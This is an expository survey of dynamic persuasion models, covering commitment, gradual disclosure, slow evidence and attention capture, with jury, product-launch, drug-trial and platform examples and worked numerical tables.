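### Late disclosure or small doses

With no final date, the result depends on how much the two sides' preferences differ. Suppose the market size has no trend, its volatility is about 22% a year, and both sides discount at 5% a year. On its own, a head office with belief y would launch when the market size reaches 2/y. This threshold is 6.7 at the prior of 0.3 and 2 when it knows the product is good. The manager wants to wait longer because she counts the launch cost as more than 1.

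If the sender can commit, she stays silent until the market reaches a certain size and then reveals everything. The head office will wait for this only until the size reaches 12.2. If she wants to launch a good product at 12.2 or earlier, she can do so without commitment, because by then she also wants the head office to know the truth. If she would rather launch later, her promise to reveal the truth at 12.2 is not credible.

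Orlov and colleagues use the term "pipetting" for what she does instead. The table compares two managers. One counts the cost as 4, and so would like to launch a good product at a market size of 8. The other counts it as 10 and would like to wait until the market size reaches 20.

| | Manager who wants to wait for 8 | Manager who wants to wait for 20 |
|---|---|---|
| With commitment | Truth at 8 | Truth at 12.2 |
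| Without commitment | Truth at 8 | Small doses from 6.7 to 10.5, the rest at 20 |
| Head office's payoff without commitment, at a market size of 2 | 0.131 | 0.090 |
| Head office's payoff with no information, at a market size of 2 | 0.090 | 0.090 |

The manager who wants to wait for 20 says nothing until the market reaches 6.7, where the head office is about to launch. She then identifies a few good products, which go ahead, and the head office's belief that the others are good falls just enough for it to wait. She does this again each time the market reaches a new high. By the time it reaches 10.5, she has identified 45% of the good products and the belief about the rest has fallen to 0.19. She can then stop identifying products, because the head office is pessimistic enough to wait for the full truth at 20.

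The head office gains nothing from the doses. After each one, launching is still among its best choices whether or not the news is good, so it does no better than if it launched without the study. The manager gains a lot, since at a market size of 2 her payoff is −0.72 if nobody produces any information, about zero with small doses and 0.018 with commitment. Orlov and colleagues prove that a sender who wants delay always gains from controlling information that could affect the decision, whereas the receiver gains only when the conflict is small. Full disclosure at a late date is credible at more priors if the two sides' launch costs are closer or learning the truth is worth more. If bad products are worthless, a more volatile market also helps, because it tends to reach the disclosure point sooner.

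The same analysis applies to drug recalls. If a drug seems fairly safe, the regulator waits, and the company eventually runs a decisive trial and withdraws the drug itself if the result is bad. If the regulator already suspects the drug, the company runs trials that have only a small chance of finding harm, and the regulator forces a recall if they do. Orlov and colleagues suggest that companies might hand trials to contract research organisations partly to make their promises believable. They predict that outsourced trials happen later but are more informative than in-house ones. So far they have supported the theory with anecdotes about particular drugs and have not tested that prediction.

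### Why a sender in a hurry reveals everything

A manager who wants an early launch has the opposite problem, because she needs the head office to believe she will stay silent. Suppose she gets θX + 1 from a launch, where the extra 1 is a private benefit such as a promotion. The head office still pays the launch cost of 1, and the market behaves as before.

At a market size of 4, the head office on its own would launch at a belief of 1/2 or more. With commitment, the manager would use the prosecutor's signal, which moves the belief from 0.3 to either 0 or 1/2, and then say nothing more. The head office would launch with probability 0.6. Without commitment, this plan unravels:

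1. Suppose the belief has reached 1/2 and the head office waits for a moment instead of launching. The market may shrink slightly, and a belief of 1/2 is then too low for a launch.
2. The manager would want to rescue the launch, so she would run another study to raise the belief a little further or show that the product is bad.
3. The head office expects this study and values it, because it might prevent the launch of a bad product. A moment's wait costs almost nothing, so at a belief of 1/2 it prefers to wait.
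4. The manager must therefore bring the belief above 1/2 to get a launch today. But the same reasoning applies at the higher belief, and it pushes the standard up again.

The process ends with the manager revealing everything immediately. If she deviates by staying silent, the head office expects her to give in a moment later and keeps waiting. The first step depends on the market moving randomly. Over a short interval, the cost of waiting is proportional to the interval's length, but the market's typical movement is proportional to the square root of that length. For a short enough interval, the value of the extra study therefore exceeds the cost of waiting for it.

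| Market size today | Manager's payoff with commitment | If nobody can produce information | Without commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.80 | 1.08 | 1.50 |
| 8 | 3.40 | 3.40 | 2.70 |

In the second row, the manager would be better off if she could not run studies. At a market size of 8, the head office would then launch every product, since it only needs a belief of 0.25 that a product is good. But because it knows that she can reveal whether a product is good, it waits for her to do so and then launches only the 30% that are.

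Orlov and colleagues prove that immediate full disclosure is always an equilibrium here. If the market is still too small for the head office to launch even a good product, this is the only possible outcome in a Markov equilibrium, where both sides' choices depend only on the current market size and belief. For larger markets there may be other equilibria, but the manager still does worse than with no information if the belief is only slightly above the head office's standalone threshold. Both this result and the one about small doses hold even if the manager already knows the quality, provided that the head office learns only from the results of her studies, not from her choice of study.

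The prosecutor does not face this difficulty if there is no outside news. Suppose the jury tries to hold out for a belief of 0.6, at a delay cost of 0.1 a day. If the prosecutor stops at 0.55, the jury can convict now or wait for another test that moves its belief to 0 or 0.6. The test would raise its chance of a correct verdict from 0.55 to 0.633, which is less than the delay cost, so it convicts. A jury that convicts at 0.55 will also convict at 0.5, because a test that moves its belief to 0 or 0.55 is worth only 0.091. The standard therefore falls back to 1/2, and the jury can believe that the prosecutor will provide no more information after the static signal, because she has no reason to.

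A receiver's private information can tempt the sender to keep testing. Suppose some juries convict at 0.5 and others only at 0.8, and the prosecutor cannot tell them apart. She first brings the belief to 1/2, where lenient juries are meant to convict. Any jury that does not convict must be strict, so she would then run a second test to bring its belief to 0 or 0.8. A lenient jury that pretended to be strict would be right 87.5% of the time after that test. It therefore waits too, since its payoff would be 0.775 after a day's wait, compared with 0.5 from convicting at once. Orlov and colleagues compare their unraveling with a result in Pak Hung Au's *Dynamic Information Disclosure* (2015), where the receiver has private information about his own preferences. In Orlov and colleagues' model, everyone knows the receiver's preferences and the moving market tempts the sender, but in both models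 she suffers because she cannot promise to stop.

The unraveling also depends on evidence that the receiver can check. In a related model by Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko (2016), the sender can only make claims that the receiver cannot verify, and a sender who wants early action cannot reveal the truth in any equilibrium.

### Using up the surplus in advance

Koh and Sanguanmoo find that a sender who wants attention does not need intertemporal commitment, because she can always find a plan that is best for her at the outset and that she never wants to change later.

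The problem with promising the truth on day 3 is that the jury's interim surplus, the amount by which it prefers waiting to an immediate verdict, grows over time. On day 1 the jury expects 0.8 from waiting two more days and 0.7 from an immediate verdict, so it would accept a one-day delay past day 3. By day 2 it would accept a two-day delay. The sender can solve this by giving the jury some information along the way, so that the value of an immediate verdict rises as fast as the value of waiting.

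| Day | Jury's belief in guilt | Payoff from deciding that day | Payoff from continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0 or 1 | 1 | – |

The payoffs leave out the delay costs the jury has already incurred. On day 1, the belief moves to 0.8 with probability 1/6 and to 0.2 otherwise. The jury still waits until day 3 and learns the truth, so the prosecutor gets exactly what she would get with commitment. But now the jury is indifferent every day, and if the prosecutor tried to add a day, the jury would give its verdict at once.

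The sender's own messages bind her because she cannot take information back. Once she has moved the jury's belief from 0.3 to 0.2 or 0.8, the jury can be right 80% of the time without further help from her, and nothing she does later can lower that. If she stays silent on day 1 to save her evidence, the jury can acquit without losing anything, since waiting three more days for the truth would raise its payoff by 0.3 through greater accuracy and lower it by 0.3 through delay.

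The general argument is by contradiction. Suppose that partway through a plan that was best for the sender at the outset, she finds a better plan for the remaining dates, and the receiver is willing to follow it. The new plan must give him at least what he could get by acting immediately. If the old plan left him no surplus at that point, it gave him only that amount. She could therefore have included the new plan from the beginning without weakening his reasons to wait at earlier dates, so the old plan was not the best one.

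This reverses the earlier advice to pool all the "continue" messages into one. Pooling gives the receiver the strongest incentive to wait, but a sender who cannot commit is better off if that incentive is only as strong as necessary. If it were stronger, she would be tempted to change the plan.

The 2026 version of *Attention Capture*, which adds Weijie Zhong as an author, extends the result to senders who also care about the state and the action. It shows that when decisions are made on discrete dates, every outcome that is best under commitment can also arise in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which neither side wants to depart from its strategy at any point. Koh and colleagues use this theorem to determine which of their own plans need extra messages.

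Whether the sender must be able to bind herself depends on attitudes to time risk. If both payoffs are convex in time, the best plan keeps the receiver indifferent between stopping and waiting at every date, as when a jury with a prior of 1/2 learns the truth with probability 0.2 each day. The sender can carry out such a plan with a single "continue" message, without binding herself to it. The same is true of the searches for innocence and guilt. If both payoffs are concave, the best plan usually opens with silence, which builds up a surplus, and the sender needs informative messages to use it up.

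Koh and colleagues call these messages plot twists. In the earlier example, the prosecutor said nothing until date 0.177 and then cleared 58% of the defendants. Without commitment, she can instead use occasional plot twists to move the jury's belief between two paths until that date. The lower path falls from 0.3 to 0, and the upper one rises from 0.58 to 0.71. Halfway through, the jury thinks the defendant is guilty with probability 0.15 or 0.65. It reaches date 0.177 with the same final beliefs as before, but it has been indifferent between deciding and waiting the whole time.

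Hébert and Zhong (2026), in *Engagement Maximization*, similarly find that a platform whose user can absorb only a limited amount of information at a time earns as much without full commitment as with it. The platform sends rare but decisive signals, and the user remains as uncertain as at the start until one arrives.

### Inching the goalposts

In the 2024 version of their paper, Koh and colleagues distinguish "inching" the goalposts from "teleporting" them. The example of a worker with a task of unknown length, adapted from Ely and Szydlowski's model, illustrates the difference.

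Under the manager's best plan, a worker who starts thinks his task is equally likely to be easy (three months) or hard (seven), and she promises to tell him after two months which it is. If the task is hard, the expected finishing date then moves from month 5 to month 7.

She would not want to keep that promise. Suppose she instead waits until month 3, then tells him to continue if the task is hard and also in a quarter of the cases where it is easy. When told to continue, he assigns probability 0.2 to having already done enough, and he is just willing to work the four extra months. This gains her half a month of work on average. But a worker who foresees it refuses to start, as he would if she promised nothing.

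She can avoid the problem by releasing the good news gradually. During the first two months, she tells some workers with easy tasks that their tasks are easy, and they carry on to month 3 and submit. The workers she hasn't told become steadily more pessimistic.

| Month | Belief that the task is easy, if he has heard nothing | Expected total length | Expected work remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 5 months | 5 months |
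| 1 | 0.25 | 6 months | 5 months |
| 2 | 0 | 7 months | 5 months |

A worker who has heard nothing always expects to be five months from the end. The reward of 1 just compensates him for five months of work, so he is indifferent between continuing and quitting. The manager has no reason to revise the plan, because no worker would agree to more than five further months for that reward. If she withheld the news from workers with easy tasks, those who had heard nothing would have no reason to stay. The outcome is the same as under the original plan.

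### What separates the two results

The theorems are compatible because they concern different games. Orlov and colleagues show that their Markov equilibrium with a delay-seeking sender is essentially unique, and that the sender does worse in it than with commitment when the conflict is large. *Attention Capture* shows that some equilibrium reaches the commitment outcome when the sender controls all the information.

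The public market size is an important difference because it can fall. The manager in the earlier example wants to wait for a market size of 20 and, with commitment, would reveal everything at 12.2. Suppose the market has reached 10. At the prior of 0.3, waiting for 12.2 is worth 2.25 to the head office and launching is worth 2, so waiting gives it a surplus of 0.25. The manager could eliminate this surplus by identifying some of the bad products and raising the belief that the others are good to 0.4, at which both choices are worth 3.

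But if the market then slips to 9, the disclosure at 12.2 is further off, and she cannot bring the head office's belief back down to 0.3. At a belief of 0.4, waiting is now worth 2.43 and launching 2.6, so the head office launches. If she had stayed silent, its belief would still be 0.3, and it would have waited, because waiting would be worth 1.82 and launching 1.70. The jury's wait for the truth can only get shorter, so the prosecutor can use up the jury's surplus without this danger. When public events can lengthen the wait, some of the surplus serves as a reserve, and if the sender uses it up, the receiver may stop waiting.

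The order of moves may matter too. In the two-year example, the manager designs each study after the head office has already waited for it. In the proof by contradiction above, the sender reconsiders her plan while the receiver is deciding whether to go on. Suppose the prosecutor wants convictions and can redesign the last day's test after the jury has sat through that day. On day 3, a jury with a belief of 0.1 expects the test to reveal the truth, but she would rather move its belief to 0 or 1/2. This doubles the chance of a conviction and gives the jury nothing of value. If day 3 is also the last possible day, the jury can't punish her by leaving. Shorter intervals between messages reduce how much she can gain by doing this, but she is still tempted to do it when the last date is known.

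The same hold-up appears in models where evidence takes time to produce. *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (2020) notes that when listening is costly and the receiver can decide at any time, he decides immediately if the sender will stop as soon as she has given just enough evidence to persuade him, and persuasion fails. Hold-up cannot arise with a receiver who considers only the current period, since he never waits in return for a promise. Orlov and colleagues cite Ely's work on such receivers as a case where long-term commitment has essentially no value.

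In Chen and Liu's model, the sender needs commitment in some cases but not in others. A supervisor wants a student to stop a risky project at her ideal date. Her best plan needs no commitment if the student is optimistic enough to reach that date unaided, but it does if he would otherwise stop too early. Chen and Liu say that the no-commitment result of Koh and his co-authors does not carry over to their setting.

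Their earlier numerical example shows why the supervisor would be tempted to break her promise. A student who believes the quality is high with probability 0.3 would stop after 6.9 months on his own. The supervisor keeps him working until month 10.5 by promising to end 63% of the low-quality projects then. By that month he has already done the extra work, so if she could redesign that one disclosure, she would end only 54% of the low-quality projects. More students would then stay on, and those who did would stop closer to her ideal date of 13.9 months. A student who foresees this will not work until month 10.5 to get the news.

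It is harder to say which feature of the model makes the interim messages ineffective. The supervisor does not control all the student's information, since he also learns from each month without a breakthrough. But this learning is more predictable than a fluctuating market, because he only becomes more pessimistic about the project's feasibility until a breakthrough comes. The supervisor also knows the quality from the start and wants to prolong some projects and shorten others, whereas the prosecutor in the example of the jury's three-day wait only wants more time.

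## When evidence takes time to produce

The senders in the earlier sections could produce any evidence instantly, so all the delay was deliberate. A real prosecutor has to find witnesses and wait for laboratory results. If she cares only about the verdict, slow evidence cannot raise her chance of conviction above the static benchmark of 60%. How far it falls below 60% depends mostly on who is harmed by the delay and who can end the search.

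In *Keeping the Listener Engaged*, by Yeon-Koo Che, Kyungmin Kim and Konrad Mierendorff, the sender chooses at every moment between running an experiment and pausing. Experimenting costs the sender and the receiver c each per unit of time, while pausing is free. Both see the result of any experiment, and the receiver then acts or keeps listening. Neither can commit to what they will do later.

Evidence comes as sudden discoveries. If the receiver's belief is p and the sender puts all her effort into a discovery that would move it to q, that discovery arrives at the rate

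λp(1 − p) / |q − p|

where λ measures how fast she can work. Take λ = 1 and the jury's prior of 0.3. A discovery that moves the belief to 1/2 arrives at a rate of 1.05, one that moves it to 0.8 at a rate of 0.42, and conclusive proof of guilt at a rate of 0.3. More accurate evidence takes longer to find. As long as nothing turns up, the belief drifts the other way.

### Why persuasion can collapse

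The prosecutor can reproduce her static signal by looking for proof of innocence. If the defendant is innocent, proof arrives at a rate of 1. If none has arrived by date 0.85, the jury's belief in guilt has risen to 1/2, and the jury convicts. It convicts with probability 0.6 and listens for 0.65 units of time on average.

But the jury gains nothing from the static signal. Listening would only lower its payoff from 0.7 to 0.7 − 0.65c, so it acquits at once, however small c is.

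Che and colleagues prove that this failure is an equilibrium at every positive cost. Suppose the jury is about to acquit. The prosecutor has one last moment to change its mind, so if she tries, she looks for the discovery most likely to arrive in time, which moves the jury's belief to exactly 1/2. That discovery is worth nothing to the jury, so the jury is right not to wait for it. The prosecutor would willingly offer more if the jury stayed, but the jury leaves because it expects the minimum.

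The collapse happens because the static signal has no value to the receiver. Suppose the jury could also convict on a lesser charge, which is its best choice at intermediate beliefs, and the prosecutor still did best with a signal that either makes the jury certain of innocence or leads it to convict on the full charge. That signal strictly benefits the jury. If the burden of listening is small enough, the jury stays to hear it, except perhaps at beliefs where the prosecutor could quickly get a conviction on the lesser charge and would settle for that.

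### A more generous standard

In other equilibria, the jury listens because it expects more than the minimum. Suppose it convicts only when its belief in guilt reaches some target above 1/2, and the prosecutor keeps looking for proof of innocence until then. The table shows four such targets when each unit of time lowers each side's payoff by 0.01 and a conviction is worth 1 to the prosecutor.

| Jury's target belief | Convictions | Average search | Jury's payoff | Prosecutor's payoff |
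|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.506 | 59% | 0.67 | 0.700 | 0.586 |
| 0.6 | 50% | 0.88 | 0.791 | 0.491 |
| 0.75 | 40% | 1.18 | 0.888 | 0.388 |
| 0.9 | 33% | 1.58 | 0.951 | 0.318 |

The first target is the lowest that makes the jury willing to start. At a cost of 0.1, this target would be about 0.58, and the conviction rate would be 52%.

The prosecutor carries on searching after the belief has passed 1/2, even though she would like to stop there and get her conviction. If she pauses, the jury expects her to resume a moment later, and since it loses almost nothing by waiting that long, it waits. Pausing gains her nothing, so she resumes, as the jury expected.

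Che and colleagues show that as c approaches zero, equilibria of this kind can give the prosecutor any payoff strictly between 0.3, her payoff from full revelation, and 0.6, the static optimum. Her payoff cannot fall much below 0.3 unless persuasion fails completely, because whenever the jury is willing to listen, she can split her effort between proof of guilt and proof of innocence. Doing so settles the case in 2/λ units of time on average and gives her at least 0.3 − 2c/λ.

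This reasoning depends on how delay and deadlines are modeled. If each day of waiting reduces the jury's payoff by a fixed amount, its standard falls back to 1/2, as it did when the prosecutor had instant evidence. That helped her then, but here it prevents her from persuading the jury, which will not wait through a search that ends at 1/2. In discrete time, the higher targets can be sustained only if the loss from waiting a period shrinks along with the amount of evidence that period produces. They can also be sustained when a deadline arrives at random, but not when everyone knows its date.

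So the model alone predicts very little about how much persuasion will take place. Depending on what the jury expects, the outcome can be no persuasion, the static optimum or nearly full disclosure, and Che and colleagues do not explain where those expectations come from.

### What to look for first

For a given target, the prosecutor wants to finish quickly, and that determines which evidence she seeks. Che and colleagues distinguish three tactics:

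- Confidence building: she looks for proof of innocence, and the jury's belief in guilt rises while none appears.
- Confidence spending: she looks for a discovery that would take the jury straight to its target, and the belief falls while none appears.
- Confidence preserving: she divides her effort equally between the two, and the belief stays where it is until something turns up.

If the target is below about 0.943 and the prosecutor has more to gain from success than the jury does, as in the table, she uses only confidence building while the jury is listening. With a very high target, that takes too long. If she uses confidence building alone to raise the jury's belief from 0.3 to 0.99, the search takes 2.33 units of time on average, and every guilty defendant's case stays open for 5.4. Dividing her effort from the start takes 1.99 on average. Her quickest plan, which averages 1.84, is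 to build confidence until the belief reaches about 0.5 and then divide her effort.

Confidence spending is also a last resort. When a customer is about to leave a shop, the salesperson has no time to build his confidence, so she makes one big claim and hopes it works. If he is only slightly too sceptical to stay, a smaller claim that keeps him in the shop is more likely to work.

### A receiver who acts every period

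A receiver who loses nothing by listening cannot cause a collapse, so we can isolate how much slowness hurts the sender. *Slow persuasion* (Escudé and Sinander, 2023) studies such a case. The receiver acts in every period, choosing whatever is best given his current belief, so he never has to decide whether to wait. The sender controls a gradual flow of public evidence and cannot exceed a maximum speed.

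Suppose the receiver takes the sender's preferred action whenever his belief is at least 1/2, and she earns a payoff for as long as he does. If she could persuade instantly, she would get 0.6 of the most she could possibly earn. With slow evidence, she reveals everything at full speed until the belief reaches 1/2 and then goes silent. The formulas in Escudé and Sinander's supplemental appendices imply that she gets

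0.6 × (3/7)^(ξ − 1), where ξ = 1/2 + √(1/4 + 2rσ²/λ)

Here r is her discount rate, σ measures the noise in the evidence and λ is the speed limit. With σ = λ = 1, she gets 0.59 when r is 0.01, 0.52 when r is 0.1 and 0.26 when r is 1. The belief eventually reaches 1/2 with probability 0.6 in each case, so her payoff falls short of 0.6 only because she has to wait. Escudé and Sinander find that this shortfall can be substantial in general, and that it closes as the speed limit rises.

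*Slow persuasion* also identifies a case in which a sender holds back information although she and the receiver both want the right decision. If the two start from different priors, they have no reason to hide anything when evidence is instant, but they may when it is slow. Suppose the receiver thinks the defendant is guilty with probability 0.55 and the sender thinks 0.9. The receiver is currently choosing the action the sender considers right. A little evidence of innocence would push his belief below 1/2 while she still thought guilt likely, and it might take a long time to bring his belief back above 1/2.

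### How long a change of belief takes

The evidence in *Slow persuasion* builds up gradually, and no single discovery settles the matter. *Best Garbling is No Garbling*, by Can Urgun and Mark Whitmeyer, uses the same kind of evidence, but the receiver acts only once. The evidence is a running total, with random noise, that drifts upwards faster if the defendant is guilty. The signal-to-noise ratio κ is the difference between the two drift rates divided by the size of the noise. The sender watches the total, chooses what to report and decides when to stop, and the receiver acts when she stops. Delay reduces the sender's payoff but not the receiver's.

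In their September 2026 version, Urgun and Whitmeyer give a lower limit on how long she needs. Let μ_τ be the receiver's final belief. Then

E[τ] ≥ (2/κ²) · ( E[Ψ(μ_τ)] − Ψ(μ₀) ), where Ψ(μ) = (2μ − 1) · ln[μ/(1 − μ)]

The expression in the large brackets measures how well the reports distinguish guilt from innocence, using the same Kullback–Leibler divergence that ranked the crowd and expert pools. The underlying evidence adds κ²/2 to this measure per unit of time, and incomplete reporting can reduce that amount but never increase it. If the sender reveals everything, the limit holds with equality. Every transparent plan with the same final beliefs therefore takes the same average time, provided that average is finite.

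The table applies this to a prosecutor with κ = 1 who stops when the belief reaches 1/2 or falls so low that she gives up. In the last column, each unit of time lowers her payoff by 0.1.

| Belief at which she gives up | Chance of conviction | Expected time | Prosecutor's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.290 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 1.08 | 0.392 |
| 0.05 | 0.56 | 1.68 | 0.388 |
| 0.01 | 0.59 | 3.00 | 0.292 |
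| 0 | 0.60 | Infinite | – |

In the static optimum, the jury acquits only defendants it is certain are innocent, but evidence of this kind would take forever to provide that certainty. The prosecutor instead lets the jury acquit defendants it still slightly suspects, accepting some waste that the static optimum avoids. Lowering the probability of guilt at which she gives up from 0.1 to 0.05 adds 5.6 percentage points to the conviction rate and takes 0.6 more units of time. Lowering it from 0.05 to 0.01 adds 3.6 points and takes 1.3 more units. At a cost of 0.1 per unit of time, she does best to give up at about 0.08.

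Doubling the signal-to-noise ratio divides all these times by four. She then gives up only when her belief falls to about 0.02, and the conviction rate rises from 53% to 58%. Urgun and Whitmeyer prove that better evidence always has this effect, and that steeper delay costs have the opposite effect.

### The disclosure clock

If each extra day of delay hurts the sender more than the last, she prefers a predictable delay to an uncertain one with the same average. A blurred report might take longer on average but be more predictable, so the limit on average time is not enough to determine whether she should blur her evidence.

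Urgun and Whitmeyer compare blurred and transparent reports using what they call a disclosure clock. The clock's reading at date t is the time that a hypothetical audience who sees all the evidence as it arrives would take to reach the belief that the receiver holds at t. The clock stops while the sender says nothing, runs slowly if she adds noise, and jumps forward a week if she publishes a week's stored evidence at once. Their main theorem assumes that the reading at date t never exceeds t.

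Under this assumption, any blurred plan corresponds to some rule for stopping undisguised evidence, with the clock reading as the stopping date. The sender can replace the plan with the least risky such rule that leads to the same final beliefs. Suppose she wants the jury's belief to end at 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. She could toss a coin, end half the cases immediately and run the rest until the belief reaches 0.1 or 0.5. Or she could run every case, stop whenever the belief reaches 0.1 or 0.5, and stop at 0.3 only from a certain date on. Both rules take 0.54 units on average, but the second avoids mixing instant endings with long trials.

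A Root barrier, which sets a cutoff date for each belief, always has the least spread in stopping dates among transparent rules with the same final beliefs. Its average stopping date equals the average clock reading, which is never later than the calendar date, so it beats the blurred plan under every increasing convex delay cost. Blurring adds time-risk in this sense. The sender can therefore leave the evidence untouched and persuade just by choosing when to stop. The result also requires that she learn about the case only from the evidence as it arrives.

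The clock assumption matters a great deal. Urgun and Whitmeyer construct a case where the sender does better by blurring the evidence than by revealing it all. The prior is 1/2, κ is about 0.86 and the receiver needs a belief just under 2/3. The sender stays silent until date 1 and then reports only whether the evidence so far points to guilt. A favourable report has probability 1/2 and moves the belief to 2/3. If she revealed everything, the belief would reach 2/3 by date 1 with a probability of only about 0.43. Blurring succeeds more often because a favourable report pools moderately strong evidence with very strong evidence.

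With transparent evidence, the belief takes 0.62 units of time on average to reach either 1/3 or 2/3, but it sometimes takes far more than 1 unit. The summary always takes exactly 1 unit. If delay is harmless until shortly after date 1 and very harmful from then on, the sender prefers the summary.

Urgun and Whitmeyer regard the rapid release of evidence that their clock assumption excludes as pathological, which seems too strong. A pass-or-fail verdict at the end of a clinical trial delivers a coarse summary of a long record all at once, which violates the assumption in the same way. Their theorem applies better to evidence that the sender publishes as it comes in, with or without noise.

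### Who can end the research

So far the prosecutor alone has decided when the evidence stops. In Urgun and Whitmeyer's model, the jury has a fixed delay cost and can leave whenever it likes, while the prosecutor can still commit to her reporting plan. They show that the transparency result still holds under a stricter condition: after a silence, she may not catch up by releasing evidence faster than it arrives. For any equilibrium with blurred reports, some transparent plan then produces the same final beliefs and ends earlier on average, unless the reports already ran at full speed. For example, if her blurred reports run at half speed and keep the jury for two units of time, she can instead show it everything for one unit and stop. The jury is willing to stay for that, and both sides save one unit of time.

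The jury's impatience hurts the prosecutor even when she is transparent. Suppose κ = 1, the jury loses 0.05 per unit of time, and the prosecutor loses nothing by waiting. She reveals everything and stops once the jury's belief in guilt reaches a fixed target. A target of 1/2 fails for the usual reason. Her best fixed target is about 0.65, and the jury acquits once its belief falls to 0.17. It convicts 28% of defendants, fewer than it would if it learned the truth about all of them.

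Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, look at what changes when the power to end the research moves from one side to the other. An informer, such as a drug company, pays for research on a product, and an evaluator, such as a regulator, approves or rejects it. The evidence is again a noisy running total, but the company can only continue or stop. Che and colleagues describe the three regimes as follows:

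- If the informer has authority, she stops as soon as the evaluator is barely willing to approve.
- If the evaluator has authority, he commits in advance to the belief at which he will approve.
- If neither can commit, the only equilibrium outcome is the best one for the evaluator, because he can turn down an application and the informer must then either continue the research or abandon the product.

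We can apply the first two regimes to the jury example, with κ = 1, a research cost of 0.05 per unit for the prosecutor and no delay cost for the jury. If the prosecutor has authority, she stops when the probability of guilt reaches 1/2 or gives up when it falls to 0.044. The jury convicts 56% of defendants and gets a payoff of 0.7, the same as under the static signal. If the jury can commit to a standard, its best choice is about 0.9. It then convicts 24% of defendants and gets 0.89. The jury does not set a higher standard because the prosecutor would give up sooner, and at 0.9 she already abandons cases when the probability falls to 0.11.

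The first regime works for the informer only because the evaluator cannot decide until she applies. Che and colleagues point out that if he could decide at any time and lost something by waiting, he would reject immediately. The outcome in the third regime is likewise unique only because the informer cannot pause her research without abandoning the product. If she could, self-fulfilling expectations would again support a range of outcomes.

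### Learning in private while persuading

In all these models, someone has to spend resources to produce the evidence. But a government that receives regular data on a new vaccine keeps learning even if it publishes nothing. *Persuading while Learning* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2025) studies a sender who privately receives one free signal per period and wants people to adopt a product as early as possible. She commits in advance to what she will reveal. Each period, a new receiver arrives and sees everything she has published. The analysis also covers a single forward-looking receiver, because the sender can promise to say nothing more once he is ready to adopt.

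The sender must decide whether to use her evidence now or keep it until she knows more. Suppose a prosecutor with the usual prior of 0.3 privately sees a first report that is right 75% of the time and later a second, independent report that is right 80% of the time.

| Value of a later conviction, relative to an early one | Convicted after the first report | Convicted after the second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
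| Below 0.625 | 47% | 0% | 47% |
| 0.625 to 0.92 | 33% | 21% | 55% |
| 0.92 to 1 | 5% | 52% | 57% |

In the top row the prosecutor is greedy, like the advisor in the repeated investment example. She pools all the defendants whose first report points to guilt with a few of the others. That leaves her only weak cases, in which the probability of guilt stays below 1/2 even if a second report points to guilt. If she waits, she can pool strong cases with weak ones after the second report and use more of what she has learned.

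She waits only when the second report is good but not perfect. If it were worthless, she would have no reason to wait. If it revealed the truth, she could convict 47% of defendants now and another 13% later, reaching the full 60%, so the early convictions would not reduce her total.

Arieli and colleagues prove that in each period the sender should persuade the receiver to adopt when her private belief falls in an interval around the receiver's threshold. For a given chance of adoption, this policy reveals the least information and so leaves her the most scope for persuasion later. The theorem requires that a sender who is better informed today will be better informed tomorrow, which holds if her signals are independent given the state.

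They then show that the greedy plan is best if her belief moves up or down one step at a time and she is impatient enough. She can carry it out by being fully transparent, publishing her exact belief every period, until it is one step below the threshold. At the next date she either admits that her belief has fallen or recommends adoption, with just enough bad cases mixed in to leave the receiver's belief at the threshold. If the threshold is 1/2 and her belief can reach it exactly, a discount factor of 0.625 or less is sufficient when signals are right 75% of the time, and 0.82 or less when they are right 90% of the time.

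It is an open question whether a more patient sender who starts out uninformed should also be greedy. Arieli and colleagues show that the greedy plan can fail for a patient sender who has some private information at the start. Waiting helps partly because the sender can store evidence and pool it later, as in the pass-or-fail example where blurring worked better than transparency.

### When the receiver is the bottleneck

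Evidence can also be slow because the receiver cannot absorb it any faster. The platform studied by Hébert and Zhong gains from holding a user's attention, but the limit on how fast he can take in information still constrains it.

Suppose a user has the jury's payoffs and a prior of 1/2, and loses 1 for each unit of time he waits. He can reduce his uncertainty, measured by Shannon entropy with natural logarithms, by at most 1 per unit of time. Without this limit, the platform could hold him for 0.5 units on average by promising to reveal the truth. With the limit, learning the truth would take 0.69 units, so he would lose more by waiting than he would gain from the truth.

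| | Final beliefs | Average time | User's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| User chooses the information | 0.27 or 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Platform chooses it | 0.08 or 0.92 | 0.42 | 0 |

The platform keeps the user nearly four times as long as he would choose, and he ends up with more extreme beliefs. He makes better decisions, but the time he spends cancels the whole benefit. At a prior of 0.3 he has less to learn, and the platform can keep him for only 0.06 units of time.

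To get this outcome, the platform sends rare, decisive signals. At every moment there is a small, constant chance that a signal will move the user's belief straight to 0.08 or 0.92, which is just enough to keep him on the platform.

The results change if the platform earns money only from content that is useless to the user, such as advertising that he cannot tell apart from the rest. Hébert and Zhong show that the platform then gives him exactly the useful information he would have chosen himself, mixed with enough useless content to use up his gain. In the example, he spends 0.11 units on the useful part and 0.12 on the rest. In their other application, a teacher has a student who cares only about a test. If the teacher values all learning equally, she teaches only what is on the test, but in more depth than the student wants. If she values only what is not on the test, she teaches just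 enough test material to keep him from leaving.

The platform needs sudden signals to do any of this. If the user's belief can only move smoothly, as with Urgun and Whitmeyer's evidence, it has to pass through 0.73 on its way from 1/2 to 0.92. At 0.73 the user already knows as much as he wants to, so he leaves. Hébert and Zhong prove that, with two possible states, the platform can then do no better than give him the information he would have chosen for himself.
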